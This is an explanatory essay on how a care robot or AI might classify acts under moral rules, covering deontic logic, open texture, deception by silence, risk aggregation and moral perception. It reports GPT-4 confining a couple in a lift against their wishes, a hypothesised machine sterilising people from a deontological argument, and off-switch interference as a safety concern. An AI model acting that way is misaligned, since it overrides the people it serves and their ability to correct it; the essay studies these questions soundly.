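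For a single decision in a single flat, the robot can reasonably ignore effects as remote as a dictator in the 22nd century. That changes when a company installs the same robot in a million homes. Suppose that the robot's companionship makes lonely people happier but also leads their families to visit a little less. If the effect in each home were one unit, independent of the others and equally likely to be good or bad, the total would typically be around 800 units either way, whereas a consistent effect of one unit per home would add up to a million. A consistent effect is also easier to discover, because the company can compare homes with the robot to similar homes without it.

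## How does it tell whether an act falls under a rule?

Suppose the care robot accepts that lying is forbidden, knows that the man refused his tablet, and can predict what his daughter will believe if it tells her he took the tablet. To apply the rule, the robot still needs the premise that telling her this now would be lying. That premise connects the act-type the rule covers to the act-token, which is the particular act the robot would perform.

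### What the logic leaves out

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic with a paper in 1951. In it, "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" apply to act-types. If L is lying and F means "forbidden", the norm is simply

F(L)

This notation has no names for individual acts, so it can't express the claim that a particular remark is a lie. Jaakko Hintikka, another Finnish logician, added them. In his version, small letters stand for individual acts and capitals for their properties, so La might mean that Allen's saying he has a thousand dollars in his pocket is a lie. The norm then becomes

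∀x O¬Lx

which means that every act ought to be something other than a lie. In other words, any act that is a lie is forbidden. If Fx means that act x is forbidden, the robot can reason like this:

1. ∀x(Lx → Fx): any act that is a lie is forbidden.
2. La: telling the daughter "he took it" would be a lie.
3. Fa: so telling her this is forbidden.

Line 3 follows if the other two lines are true, but the logic can't show that line 2 is true. To find out whether Allen lied, someone has to check his pocket and establish what he believed was in it.

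The robot also has to classify its remark before making it, so it can only classify a description of what it might say. That description may leave out the feature that determines whether a rule applies.

### One act has many descriptions

In her book *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man moving his arm up and down. He is also working a pump, filling a house's water tank and, because someone has poisoned the water, poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe held that he is performing one action with four true descriptions. The action can be intentional under one description but not another. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is intentionally pumping water but not intentionally poisoning anyone.

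When the robot tells the worried daughter "He has had a quiet evening", it is answering a question, calming her, keeping a confidence and perhaps deceiving her. All of these descriptions can be true at once, and a plain prohibition applies if any one of them matches it. If the robot is deceiving her, its answer falls under the rule against deceiving, whatever else it is doing. But the robot has no complete list of descriptions to check, and if its task is to reassure the daughter, it might consider its answer only as reassurance.

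Kant's test is harder to apply because the agent must choose how to describe its act. It must state a maxim, the principle on which it acts, and ask whether everyone could act on it. Anscombe objected in 1958 that the test is useless without some account of which descriptions may go into the maxim. "I say something soothing when a relative rings" passes easily, while "I mislead relatives when the truth would worry them" probably does not. The same difficulty arose for the modern version of the test in the case of the ambulance driver who used his siren to get to an appointment.

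### Rule words have open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt" around it, a feature philosophers call open texture. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formalising law for AI, lists toy cars, bicycles and tanks on war memorials as doubtful cases. More facts about the toy car won't remove the doubt, because everyone may already know its size, speed and weight.

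Better drafting helps only up to a point. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Hart's explanation that people who make rules for the future suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The council that banned vehicles never imagined a child in a pedal car, so it never decided whether the child's fun matters more than other people's quiet. Whoever applies the rule to the pedal car has to make that decision.

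Suppose the robot must never physically restrain a patient, and one night it parks in the doorway to keep the confused man from wandering into the street. It hasn't touched him, but he can't get out. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), the American judge Kevin Newsom tested the phrase "physically restrained", among others, on ChatGPT.

"Harm" is just as open to interpretation. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift and told it to obey Asimov's three laws, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them in the lift for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it judged that confining them now risked doing more harm than good,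 and let them out. GPT-4 had begun to count confinement as a serious harm under the same wording of the law.

### Intentions, and doing as against allowing

Some types of act depend on the agent's state of mind. If a sensor misreads the box and the robot therefore tells the daughter that her father took his tablet, it says something false but doesn't lie. It would be lying if it knew he hadn't taken it. A machine that classifies its own acts therefore needs a record of why it chose them. In the functional sense, the robot intends whatever effects its plan depends on.

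When a machine classifies what other people do, their intentions may also differ from the results. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) label conversations separately for harmful intent and harmful content, a distinction that a single "harassment" label would miss. A user who asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a colleague shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses, while a user who asks for a summary of a forum thread may receive harassing material without having wanted any.

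Other act-types depend on whether the agent causes a harm or allows it. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, but it isn't always clear which one an act is. A doctor who switches off a ventilator at a patient's request seems to let the patient die, while an intruder who flips the same switch kills him. Suppose the robot has reminded the man about his insulin every evening for a year and then stops. It has only omitted something, but if he has come to rely on the reminders, stopping them looks more like causing harm. The answer depends on what the robot had led him to expect, which it can't determine from camera images alone.

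### Words that already contain a judgement

Thin terms such as "wrong" only evaluate an act, while thick terms such as "cruel" and "generous" also describe it. Many rules use thick terms, which makes it hard for an agent to classify an act first and judge it afterwards. For example, someone who causes pain for fun is cruel, but a dentist who causes more pain is not. To apply the word "cruel", the agent has to judge whether the pain was justified, which is already a moral question.

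*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes an animal-cruelty case in which another American judge, Joshua Deahl, asked a language model whether leaving a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98°F day (about 37°C) harms it. A model can answer that from facts about heat and dogs. The answer doesn't settle whether the owner was cruel, which may also depend on what she knew and why she left the dog there.

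Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could separate the two parts. Some think that "cruel" combines a description, roughly "causing suffering", with disapproval. If so, a machine could learn the description and apply it without sharing the disapproval. McDowell and others reply that no purely descriptive word picks out the same acts, so that only someone who grasps the point of calling things cruel could tell which new cases belong. If McDowell is right, a designer could not write a purely factual checklist for cruelty and hand it to a machine with no other moral knowledge, though a trained network might still pick up the pattern. (Whether anyone literally sees that an act is cruel is a separate dispute.)

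### Is the robot's silence deception?

Suppose the daughter asks how her father is, and the robot tells her about his dinner but doesn't mention the tablet. The robot isn't lying, because lying is usually defined as asserting something you believe to be false, and it has asserted nothing about the tablet. Deception is broader than lying, because it includes intentionally causing someone to believe something false by staying silent.

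Whether the robot's silence deceives her depends on what she takes it to mean. If the robot has reported every missed dose for a year, she will reasonably conclude from its silence that he took tonight's, so the silence may deceive her. If the robot has never discussed his medicine with her, she can conclude nothing from its silence.

The robot's intention matters too. One test is whether it would have chosen the same words if it had expected her to draw no conclusion about the tablet. It passes if it mentioned dinner because she likes to hear about dinner. But if it chose "He has had a quiet evening" so that she would assume all was well with the medicine, it fails, and the remark is deceptive even though it is true.

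The robot could say instead, "I don't discuss his medicine unless he asks me to." That is honest and keeps the secret, but only if the robot says it every time. If it says this only when he refuses a dose, she will soon work out what it means, and the robot will have broken his confidence. So the robot has to consider how it answers on other nights to classify tonight's answer.

### When the robot isn't sure

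The robot will often be unable to settle whether a remark would count as deceiving. Suppose it has an absolute rule against deception and is 99% sure that each of its next 100 remarks is acceptable. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a robot makes one such remark a day, the probability of at least one breach over a year is about 97%. A robot that refused to risk any breach would have to stop talking, and it would still have to judge whether its silence deceived anyone.

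The rule might forbid an act only if the probability of a breach is above a threshold of, say, 5%, but the result then depends on whether the threshold applies to each act or to the whole series. If it applies to each act, all 100 remarks are allowed, although at least one breach is more likely than not. If it applies to the series, the robot may make five such remarks, with a combined risk of 4.9%, but not a sixth, which would raise the risk to 5.9%.

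Frank Jackson and Michael Smith turned this into an argument against absolutist theories in 2006. They imagined a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him is the only way to save them. The theory allows this if he is a murderer but absolutely forbids it if he is innocent. If the probability that he is innocent is 4%, below the 5% threshold, shooting him is permitted. A second skier, on another slope, is in the same position. The theory permits each shot considered separately, but it forbids shooting both skiers, because the probability that at least one is innocent is 7.8%.

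Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that each person has a separate claim not to be killed, so only the risk to each skier counts. This is a reasonable answer for two strangers on different mountains. It helps the care robot less, because the robot may make all 100 remarks to the same daughter, and she has a claim against being deceived in any of them.

### Would absolute rules make AI safer?

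*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) argues that designers should give advanced AI systems absolute constraints anyway, as a safeguard. Suppose a machine concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people. Either its designers would want this on reflection or something has gone wrong with the machine. If, for illustration, the designers put the first possibility at one in a million and the second at one in a hundred, the machine is 10,000 times more likely to be faulty than right. An absolute prohibition will therefore almost always improve its behaviour. Barrington adds that a machine with a duty not to interfere with its off switch would leave the switch alone even if it would prefer to keep running.

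The argument depends on classification, as Barrington recognises when he requires a "sufficiently well-articulated" prohibition. A machine that must not kill might still make people so miserable that they kill themselves. In one of his proposed designs, one module seeks the best results and another vetoes forbidden acts, so the safeguard works only if the second module recognises those acts.

Barrington deals with risk by multiplying the seriousness of a breach by its probability and rounding the result. Suppose killing one person counts as −1 and the machine rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 1% risk of killing one person comes to −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the machine may take the risk for a good enough reason. A 1% risk of killing a thousand people comes to −10, so the constraint still applies. A theory that ignored all 1% risks would treat the two cases alike.

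With the rounding alone, the robot would still approve all 100 remarks one at a time. Barrington suggests finer rounding for an agent that has already taken some risk. That would prevent the 63% result, but then what the robot may say would depend on how many doubtful things it had already said, and a new robot would have more freedom than an old one. It is also unclear whether a million copies of a robot should share one risk allowance.

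Barrington's own example has another odd consequence. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers holds a bullet. If the bullet is in chamber 1, firing will kill her, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If it is in any other chamber, firing will only frighten her, and nobody's life is at stake. The 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, so Ronnie ought to fire. But if he knew where the bullet was, he ought not to fire, wherever it was. Firing would certainly kill her if the bullet were in chamber 1, and would frighten her for nothing if it were anywhere else.

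Barrington accepts this and argues that it isn't irrational by an absolutist's standards. But it would give a machine a motive to stay ignorant. If Ronnie doesn't look, he may fire and save the many, but if he looks, he will never fire, and they will die if the bullet is in chamber 1. Designers want a robot that checks whether its act would break a rule, so they would have to give it a separate duty to look.

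D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that machines with rule-based ethics would be especially safe. He points out that a simple threshold gives a machine no reason to prefer the less harmful of two forbidden acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone. Barrington's rounding is meant to avoid this problem, but D'Alessandro says that no such theory is widely accepted yet.

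His larger worry is about where ordinary moral principles may lead. Many deontologists think that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting. D'Alessandro shows how a machine might argue from this:

1. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is harming, and causing pleasure is benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
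4. The benefits of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

A powerful machine that accepted this might try to persuade people to stop having children, or even sterilise them, so that nobody could use it to help create more people. D'Alessandro notes that most people who reached such a conclusion would start to doubt the theory, but that designers can't rely on a machine to do the same.

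The weak point is line 2, which classifies parents as harming their daughter because she will one day have toothache. Hardly anyone uses "harm" that way. A machine that had learned the word's ordinary use would probably reject the line, while one that reasoned from a tidy definition might not. The example is therefore a good reason not to trust a machine just because it has the right rules, but it is less worrying if the machine classifies acts much as people do.

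Anthropic has tried to avoid most of these puzzles in the constitution it wrote for Claude. The document sets a few hard constraints, such as never assisting in an attack with biological weapons. They apply when Claude knows, or thinks it "quite likely", that its action would be of a forbidden kind. In less certain cases, Claude uses its general judgement. The constraints restrict only what Claude itself does, so it can always comply with all of them by refusing. This approach sensibly avoids both paralysis and forced choices between forbidden acts. But small risks can still add up over millions of conversations, and Anthropic accepts that Claude might unknowingly contribute to a catastrophe without violating a constraint.

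### How well language models classify

An early test was the deontology part of ETHICS, a set of moral questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. In some questions, the model judged whether a person's excuse for refusing a request was reasonable. In others, it judged whether a duty belonged to a role such as teacher. The questions came in groups of four, and a model got credit only if it answered all four correctly. The best model, which was far weaker than today's, did so for about 64% of the groups in the ordinary test and 37% in a harder one.

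In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) compared the judgements of 115 people with those of several models on cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A well-behaved guide dog breaks the rule as worded but disturbs no one, while a squawking parrot disturbs customers without breaking the rule as worded. They also wrote new cases after the first models' training data ended, so those models could not have memorised the answers.

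The wording and purpose of a rule influenced every model's judgments, as they did people's. People gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new cases than in the old ones, and so did the models, which nobody had expected. In a later experiment with four newer models, the typical correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.78. This is good evidence that the models have learned how people apply rules rather than just matching words.

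But repeated answers from the same model varied less than answers from different people. On a seven-point scale, the standard deviation was 1.16 for people but only about 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, even though the researchers had adjusted the models' randomness to match people as closely as possible. A robot that consulted such a model about a borderline case would get much the same answer every time, and those answers might not reveal that people disagree.

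Legal cases can show whether a model follows a rule when it has a reason not to. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 American federal judges. A woman had suffered $750,000 in pain and other non-financial harm in a car accident, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska has no limit. Some versions of the case used Wyoming's rule, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others used South Dakota's looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied which party seemed more sympathetic.

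GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran warn that some of the judges' "errors" may be legitimate uses of discretion, especially under South Dakota's standard. The classification was fairly easy, since the file stated where the accident happened and included the relevant precedents. The result shows that a strong model can apply a rule consistently when the materials point to one answer.

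Models agree much less when the materials don't. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. The three judged whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 37% and o3, an OpenAI model, with 36%. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time. Judges who found fault this often but at random would have agreed about 52% of the time, so the agreement beyond chance, a measure called kappa, was

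κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The requests came from a pool designed to force a choice between two values, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

One of the disagreements closely resembles the problem of the robot's silence. A parent asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the response provided one. o3 judged that the response complied with the spec because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet said that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. The two models disagreed about whether an omission can be inaccurate, and neither had overlooked anything. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements were, like this one, about interpretation.

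He and colleagues found similar disagreement about shorter rules. They adapted 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about equality and another about wanting only humanity's benefit, at least one dissented in more than 85%. Requiring all five models to agree makes disagreement look worse than it is. If each independently departed from the standard answer 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of the cases. The models were also small compared with today's best models.

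Hart would have expected this pattern, since lawyers also agree that a ban on vehicles in the park covers cars but argue about bicycles. When two careful models disagree about a borderline case, neither is necessarily mistaken. But a machine that acts on its own interpretation should at least detect that the case is borderline.

### Remedies from the law

Courts have long had to apply vague rules consistently. One of their tools is the canon of interpretation, a general instruction about how to read legal texts. A study by He and colleagues tested 12 instructions based on such canons, including one to read rules narrowly and one to read them broadly. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, models with no instruction were the least consistent, or close to it. But the benefit varied from rule to rule, and for one rule only a few of the instructions helped.

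Telling every judge to read a rule narrowly can make them agree, but it doesn't make the narrow reading right. The robot may tell the daughter that her father has had a quiet evening on a narrow reading of "do not deceive", but not on a broad one. Choosing between the readings is a moral decision. Hart also pointed out that canons of interpretation themselves need interpreting.

Lawmakers can instead rewrite the rule. He et al. had a model do this and measured how much 12 differently instructed judges disagreed, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. One rule said that a response must discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty, and it is hard to say whether a cake recipe does that. The new version said that a response must not promote or condone them, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the people who checked the revision saw no substantial change in meaning.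 But much of the agreement came from making the rule less demanding. A response no longer has to oppose anything, so a cake recipe easily complies.

Berlin and Swanda, of the technology company Cisco, write much longer definitions. Their definition of harassment is over 300 lines long and includes examples and rulings on borderline cases. They gave the same definitions to people and to models, and counted how many conversations per thousand had three judges who did not all agree about intent.

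| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |

In another test, long definitions reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with one-paragraph definitions. The people did worse partly because they could not keep such a long document in mind and relied on their own sense of the category. A model can read all 300 lines every time, so detailed rules may suit machines better than people. GPT-5.4 Nano, one of the six models in that test, still disagreed with the others far more often. Even perfect agreement would show only that the definition was clear, not that it was good.

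Berlin and Swanda's method also resembles precedent. When models disagree about a conversation, a person settles the disagreement, and the ruling becomes part of the definition. Caputo thinks people who train AI systems should learn from how judges use earlier cases. A precedent guides a later judge both as a rule and as an example, so it can help even if nobody can state the rule exactly.

Suppose the robot's supervisors rule that "He has had a quiet evening" was deceptive. The next time the man refuses a dose, the robot considers saying, "He's already asleep." It now has to classify again, by deciding whether the earlier ruling covers this remark. The ruling does if it was about true remarks that the robot makes to hide a missed dose, but not if it was about vague descriptions of the evening. Caputo acknowledges that several interpretations may fit the precedents equally well, and that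 judges then choose between them by appealing to justice or policy. The robot will face fewer such choices if its supervisors give their reasons with each ruling.

Courts also let people challenge their decisions. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* notes that a legal interpretation ideally comes with a public justification that others can criticise, appeal against or distinguish from later cases. A care company could publish its decisions on what its robots count as deception, and the man and his daughter could then object to the ruling about quiet evenings.

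## Can moral properties be perceived, and could a machine perceive them?

Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, described someone who rounds a corner and sees a group of youths pour petrol over a cat and set it alight. He wrote that "you can see that it is wrong", without working anything out, and then asked whether this is really seeing.

The care robot reached its decision about the daughter through four premises. A kind visitor who heard it remind the man about his tablet in front of guests would probably wince at his humiliation without reasoning from any premises. If she literally perceives the humiliation, the robot may need a capacity that facts and rules can't supply, but if she only judges very fast, better facts and classification may be enough for it.

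Harman accepted that moral observation exists in a weak sense. All observation depends on what the observer already believes, since nobody can see youths burning a cat without some idea of what youths, cats and burning are. Likewise, someone with a moral outlook can immediately believe that what she sees is wrong. Such beliefs can count against a principle. The principle that one should save five people rather than one sounds right for a doctor who can't treat all six victims of an accident, but hardly anyone thinks the doctor may cut up a healthy patient to give his organs to five others.

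The recent debate is mostly about the stronger claim that perceptual experience can represent moral properties such as wrongness, as well as colour and shape.

### Does the wrongness explain anything?

Harman compared the onlooker with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." That thought is evidence of a proton, because the best explanation of it includes a real proton that caused the trail. The onlooker's thought, "That's wrong", seems to be fully explained by the burning cat, her eyesight and the moral outlook she grew up with. Adding that the act really is wrong explains nothing more. Harman concluded that her thought seems to be evidence about her and not about moral facts.

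Nicholas Sturgeon answered with a test, which David Faraci describes in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (2015). If we change the scene just enough to remove the wrongness, for instance by having the youths stroke the cat, the onlooker no longer thinks that they are doing wrong. By this test, her thought depends on the wrongness. But, as Faraci points out, nobody can remove the wrongness without also changing what happens to the cat, and that change alone could explain the difference.

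A related objection is that perceiving something requires causal contact with it, and moral properties don't cause anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* sets out Justin McBrayer's reply, which depends on what moral properties are. If wrongness is a natural property, such as causing needless suffering, it has whatever effects that property has. If it resembles colour, people are in contact with it through the features that produce their response. If it is not natural, it still varies only when natural features vary, so the link between wrongness and people's beliefs about it need not be an accident.

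That last part of the reply is the weakest. A regular link is enough for reliable belief, but perception seems to require more. A nurse who knows that the man's blood sugar rises when he misses his insulin can form reliable beliefs about his blood sugar without seeing it.

### Seeing one thing by seeing another

In *Moral Perception Defended*, Robert Audi (2015) thinks that critics expect moral perception to be too much like seeing a colour. People do some things by doing others, such as greeting a friend by raising a hand. They also see some things by seeing others, such as a tree by seeing its shape and the colour of its leaves. In the same way, he argues, an observer can see a man wrong his neighbour by seeing him slash the neighbour's tyres. The act is wrong because of features the observer can see and others she already knows, such as whose car it is.

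Audi also has to explain what moral perception is like. Suppose aid workers hand out one box of food per family, and a small family gets a larger box than the others. An onlooker sees the boxes and the families, and she also has a felt sense that the distribution doesn't fit the need. Audi holds that the two combine in a single experience, and that her awareness of the injustice is a direct response to what she sees, not an inference from premises. Injustice therefore doesn't need a characteristic look to be perceived.

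This answers the complaint that nobody can say what wrongness looks like, but it also makes the claim more modest. Pekka Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, notes that Audi doesn't include wrongness in the content of perceptual experience. A critic can therefore accept nearly all of Audi's description and still say that the felt sense is a quick judgement accompanied by an emotion.

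That is roughly Väyrynen's own view. He considers two witnesses to the burning of the cat. Norma is horrified, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex lacks the emotional side of empathy, but he can tell from the cat's behaviour that it is in distress, and he uses the moral norms he knows to work out that the act is bad. The two experiences clearly feel different, and defenders of moral perception can say this is because Norma perceives the badness and Alex does not.

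Väyrynen replies with Harman's example of a physicist. After years of training, she may "just see" a proton go by, and this will feel different from a student's slow reasoning about the same vapour trail. Practice has made her judgement automatic, and protons don't need to be part of her visual experience to explain the difference. Norma may likewise have made an automatic inference that she doesn't notice and that is bound up with her horror.

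His main argument is that this explanation covers more cases. People respond similarly to a photograph of a child living on the street, a written account of someone being pushed off a bridge, and cries that they only imagine. A general ability to judge morally, whatever the source of the information, would explain all of these responses, while perception of badness could explain only those where the bad thing is in front of the observer. Defenders of moral perception can reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that only some moral beliefs come from perception. That keeps their view consistent, but they then need a second ability to account for judgments about fiction and thought experiments, and have to explain why that ability doesn't also produce the judgments they attribute to perception.

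An act can go on striking a person as wrong after she has decided that it isn't, just as two lines can go on looking unequal after someone has measured them. Väyrynen says that emotions are stubborn too, so his account predicts the same thing, and the likeness to optical illusions need not favour the defenders. He adds that people check the two kinds of appearance differently. Someone who doubts her eyes measures the lines or looks more closely, whereas someone who doubts her moral reaction tries to imagine the other side's point of view or looks for a relevant fact she has missed. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because a person who wonders whether a barn is only a painted front will also walk round it to find what she has missed.

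### What the onlooker has to know already

Philosophers appeal to moral perception partly to explain how people know moral truths. Faraci grants, for the sake of argument, that people perceive moral properties, but argues that this would not explain their moral knowledge.

He starts with an ordinary case. A bus cuts in front of Norm and Vera's car, Vera scowls, and Norm sees that she is angry. Even if he literally perceives her anger, he does so by seeing the scowl. If she were a good actor and only pretending, he would "see" anger all the same. So his perception gives him knowledge only if he already knows that scowls go with anger. Now replace the cat with a convincing mechanical one and the fire with a hologram. The onlooker will still see the act as wrong, though no animal is suffering. From such cases Faraci builds an argument that runs roughly like this:

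1. Perceptions of wrongness rest on experiences of non-moral features, such as an animal's pain.
2. They give knowledge only if the perceiver already knows a principle that connects those features with wrongness.
3. She could learn that principle from other perceptions of wrongness, but by line 2 those would need a principle too.
4. So she must know at least one such principle in some other way.

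He calls these "moral bridge principles". If he is right, a robot with excellent moral perception would still need norms from somewhere else.

Faraci says the conclusion is conditional. Seeing a bus and seeing its shape and colours may be one experience that a person can think about in two ways, in which case no principle has to connect them. If seeing agony and seeing its badness were also one experience, line 1 would fail. Faraci doubts this, because people like Alex seem able to see agony without experiencing its badness.

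Line 2 is open to question for a different reason. Some philosophers hold that a belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know why the process is reliable. Faraci answers that reliable moral perception without background knowledge would be deeply mysterious, like telepathy. That is a fair point about a person who has never learned any morals, but a neural network that had learned from thousands of scenes people had sorted into right and wrong would not be mysterious. Its knowledge would then have to come from the people who sorted the scenes, and Faraci's question applies to them.

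Sarah McGrath has an example that fits Faraci's argument less well. Alice believes on the authority of scripture that homosexuality is wrong. Then she gets to know Bob and Chuck, the couple next door, and gradually comes to believe that there is nothing wrong with their relationship. Faraci remarks that she would also have changed her mind if the neighbours had been two straight actors preparing for a play, so her new belief must rest on non-moral features that the actors could imitate. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Alice already knew a principle connecting those features with permissibility. The principles she would have stated implied that the relationship was wrong.

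### Attention, emotion and imagination

Jonna Vance and Preston Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, avoid much of this dispute by arguing that people's attention tends to go to the features that make a moral difference, and that changes in attention can change moral judgements. In an example they take from Lawrence Blum, John and Joan are sitting on an underground train while a woman stands nearby with two full shopping bags. Both can see her, but only Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable. Joan only has to notice the discomfort and need not perceive a moral property, though the theory doesn't rule that out.

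In one experiment, people saw words for 40 to 50 milliseconds and identified moral words, such as "justice" and "victim", more often than other words of similar length and frequency. Vance and Werner take this as a sign that perception gives priority to what matters morally. But Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reported in 2015 that words about fashion produce the same effect. Related words make one another easier to recognise, so the effect may come from memory and have nothing to do with morality.

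A study of generosity is more convincing. Participants accepted or rejected proposals for dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner, compared with a default of $50 each. When they had only 1.5 seconds, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own share or at their partner's, but when they had ten seconds, where they looked first made no difference. In some trials the experimenters decided which figure the participants saw first, and the effect remained, which is good evidence that attention influenced the choice and did not merely reflect it.

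It is less clear that the attention in these studies is a matter of perception. Josefa Toribio (2024) argues in *Seeing Wrongness* that what people already know and care about explains most of it, because this steers their eyes. She thinks a morally sensitive person's information is organised around moral categories, so that the relevant pieces come readily to mind, while a prejudiced person's is organised around social groups. If she is right, giving the robot a better camera would do little for its moral sensitivity.

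James Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, objects that attention alone can't give us moral knowledge. Someone who attends closely to a wince becomes aware of the wince, but she needs something else to recognize that causing it was wrong. Hutton also asks what could explain a moral conversion like Leo Tolstoy's. As a young man, Tolstoy believed that executions could be justified if they served progress. Then he watched one in Paris, heard the head fall into the box, and decided that no theory of progress could justify it. He already knew what a guillotine does, so watching the execution taught him no new fact that his theory couldn't accommodate.

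Hutton argues that emotions can justify moral beliefs. Tolstoy's horror at an execution made it seem wrong to him, which gave him some justification for believing that it was, even against his own principles. Emotions also respond to memory and background knowledge, which people need to recognise a coded racist remark and which eyesight can't supply. The justification is provisional. An angry person loses it, for example, if they notice a wry smile and realise that the insult was a joke.

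The Tolstoy case shows that emotion can overturn a moral belief, but not that the new belief is better. A medical student may faint at her first operation, but she would be foolish to conclude that surgery is wrong. Hutton accepts that some people learn unfitting emotions, such as disgust at harmless sexual preferences. He thinks a careful person can filter most of these out by watching for signs that an emotion is misplaced. To do that, though, she needs some idea of what makes an emotion misplaced, and this looks much like the other kinds of moral knowledge.

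Imagination is another candidate. Yanni Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, starts from a story by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. A woman thinks that her son has married beneath him, and finds her daughter-in-law vulgar, noisy and juvenile. She suspects that she herself is snobbish and jealous, so she tries to look again, and comes to see the girl as refreshingly simple and delightfully youthful. Murdoch adds that the girl may have emigrated or died, so that the whole change takes place in the older woman's mind.

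Ratajczyk concludes that moral perception is an imaginative exploration of a particular person or situation, not the registering of properties like wrongness. This describes well how people come to be fairer to one another. It is harder to say what makes the older woman's second picture of the girl more accurate than her first, since she might equally have talked herself into a flattering one. Ratajczyk allows that some such visions are delusions, and if the girl is dead, nobody can check whether hers is one.

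### Is it a separate kind of knowledge?

If Väyrynen is right, a person who sees that an act is cruel has taken in the facts, classified the act and drawn on her moral beliefs, too fast for her to notice. Moral perception would then be a skilful use of three things the robot needs anyway. If Hutton is right, people also have a response that can contradict their principles, and a robot without it would lack one of people's sources of moral evidence.

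One way to decide would be to give Alex plenty of time. Suppose he knows all the facts and norms that Norma knows, and classifies acts just as well when he reasons slowly. If he eventually agrees with her about every new case, her immediate response only makes her faster, and perhaps more motivated to act. If she keeps being right about cases that his principles don't cover or get wrong, she has something he lacks. It is hard, though, to establish who is right without relying on people who respond as Norma does.

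Engineers could run a version of this test on a machine. They could show it a video of the robot reminding the man in front of guests and ask what, if anything, is wrong. Then they could replace the video with a plain description containing no moral words: he has asked for privacy before, three guests are listening, he looks at the floor. If the machine judges equally well from the description, the video was only a source of facts. If it still judges worse however many plain facts they add, something in the video matters that the description can't convey.

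However, whoever writes the description has to decide what goes into it. The writer mentions that the man looks at the floor and leaves out the pattern of the carpet because she has already noticed what matters. So a machine's success with the description wouldn't show that it could manage without noticing. The robot needs to notice what matters whether or not moral properties can be perceived. It is still unclear whether seeing an act as cruel involves anything more than noticing the right features and classifying the act correctly.

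### Do wrong acts have anything in common?

A machine can learn to recognise moral properties only if they are connected with something that it can detect. Most moral philosophers accept one such connection, called supervenience, which means that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If telling the daughter about the medicine is wrong tonight but was fine last week, something else must have changed, such as her father's request for secrecy. In symbols, for any acts x and y,

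(Dx ↔ Dy for every descriptive property D) → (Mx ↔ My)

where M is any moral property. A machine with a complete description of an act would therefore have all the facts on which its moral properties depend.

Supervenience doesn't imply that the dependence is orderly, though. An endless book could list every possible situation in full detail, with "right" or "wrong" assigned to each at random. The book would satisfy supervenience as long as no situation appeared twice with different verdicts, but nobody could learn its verdicts without reading every entry.

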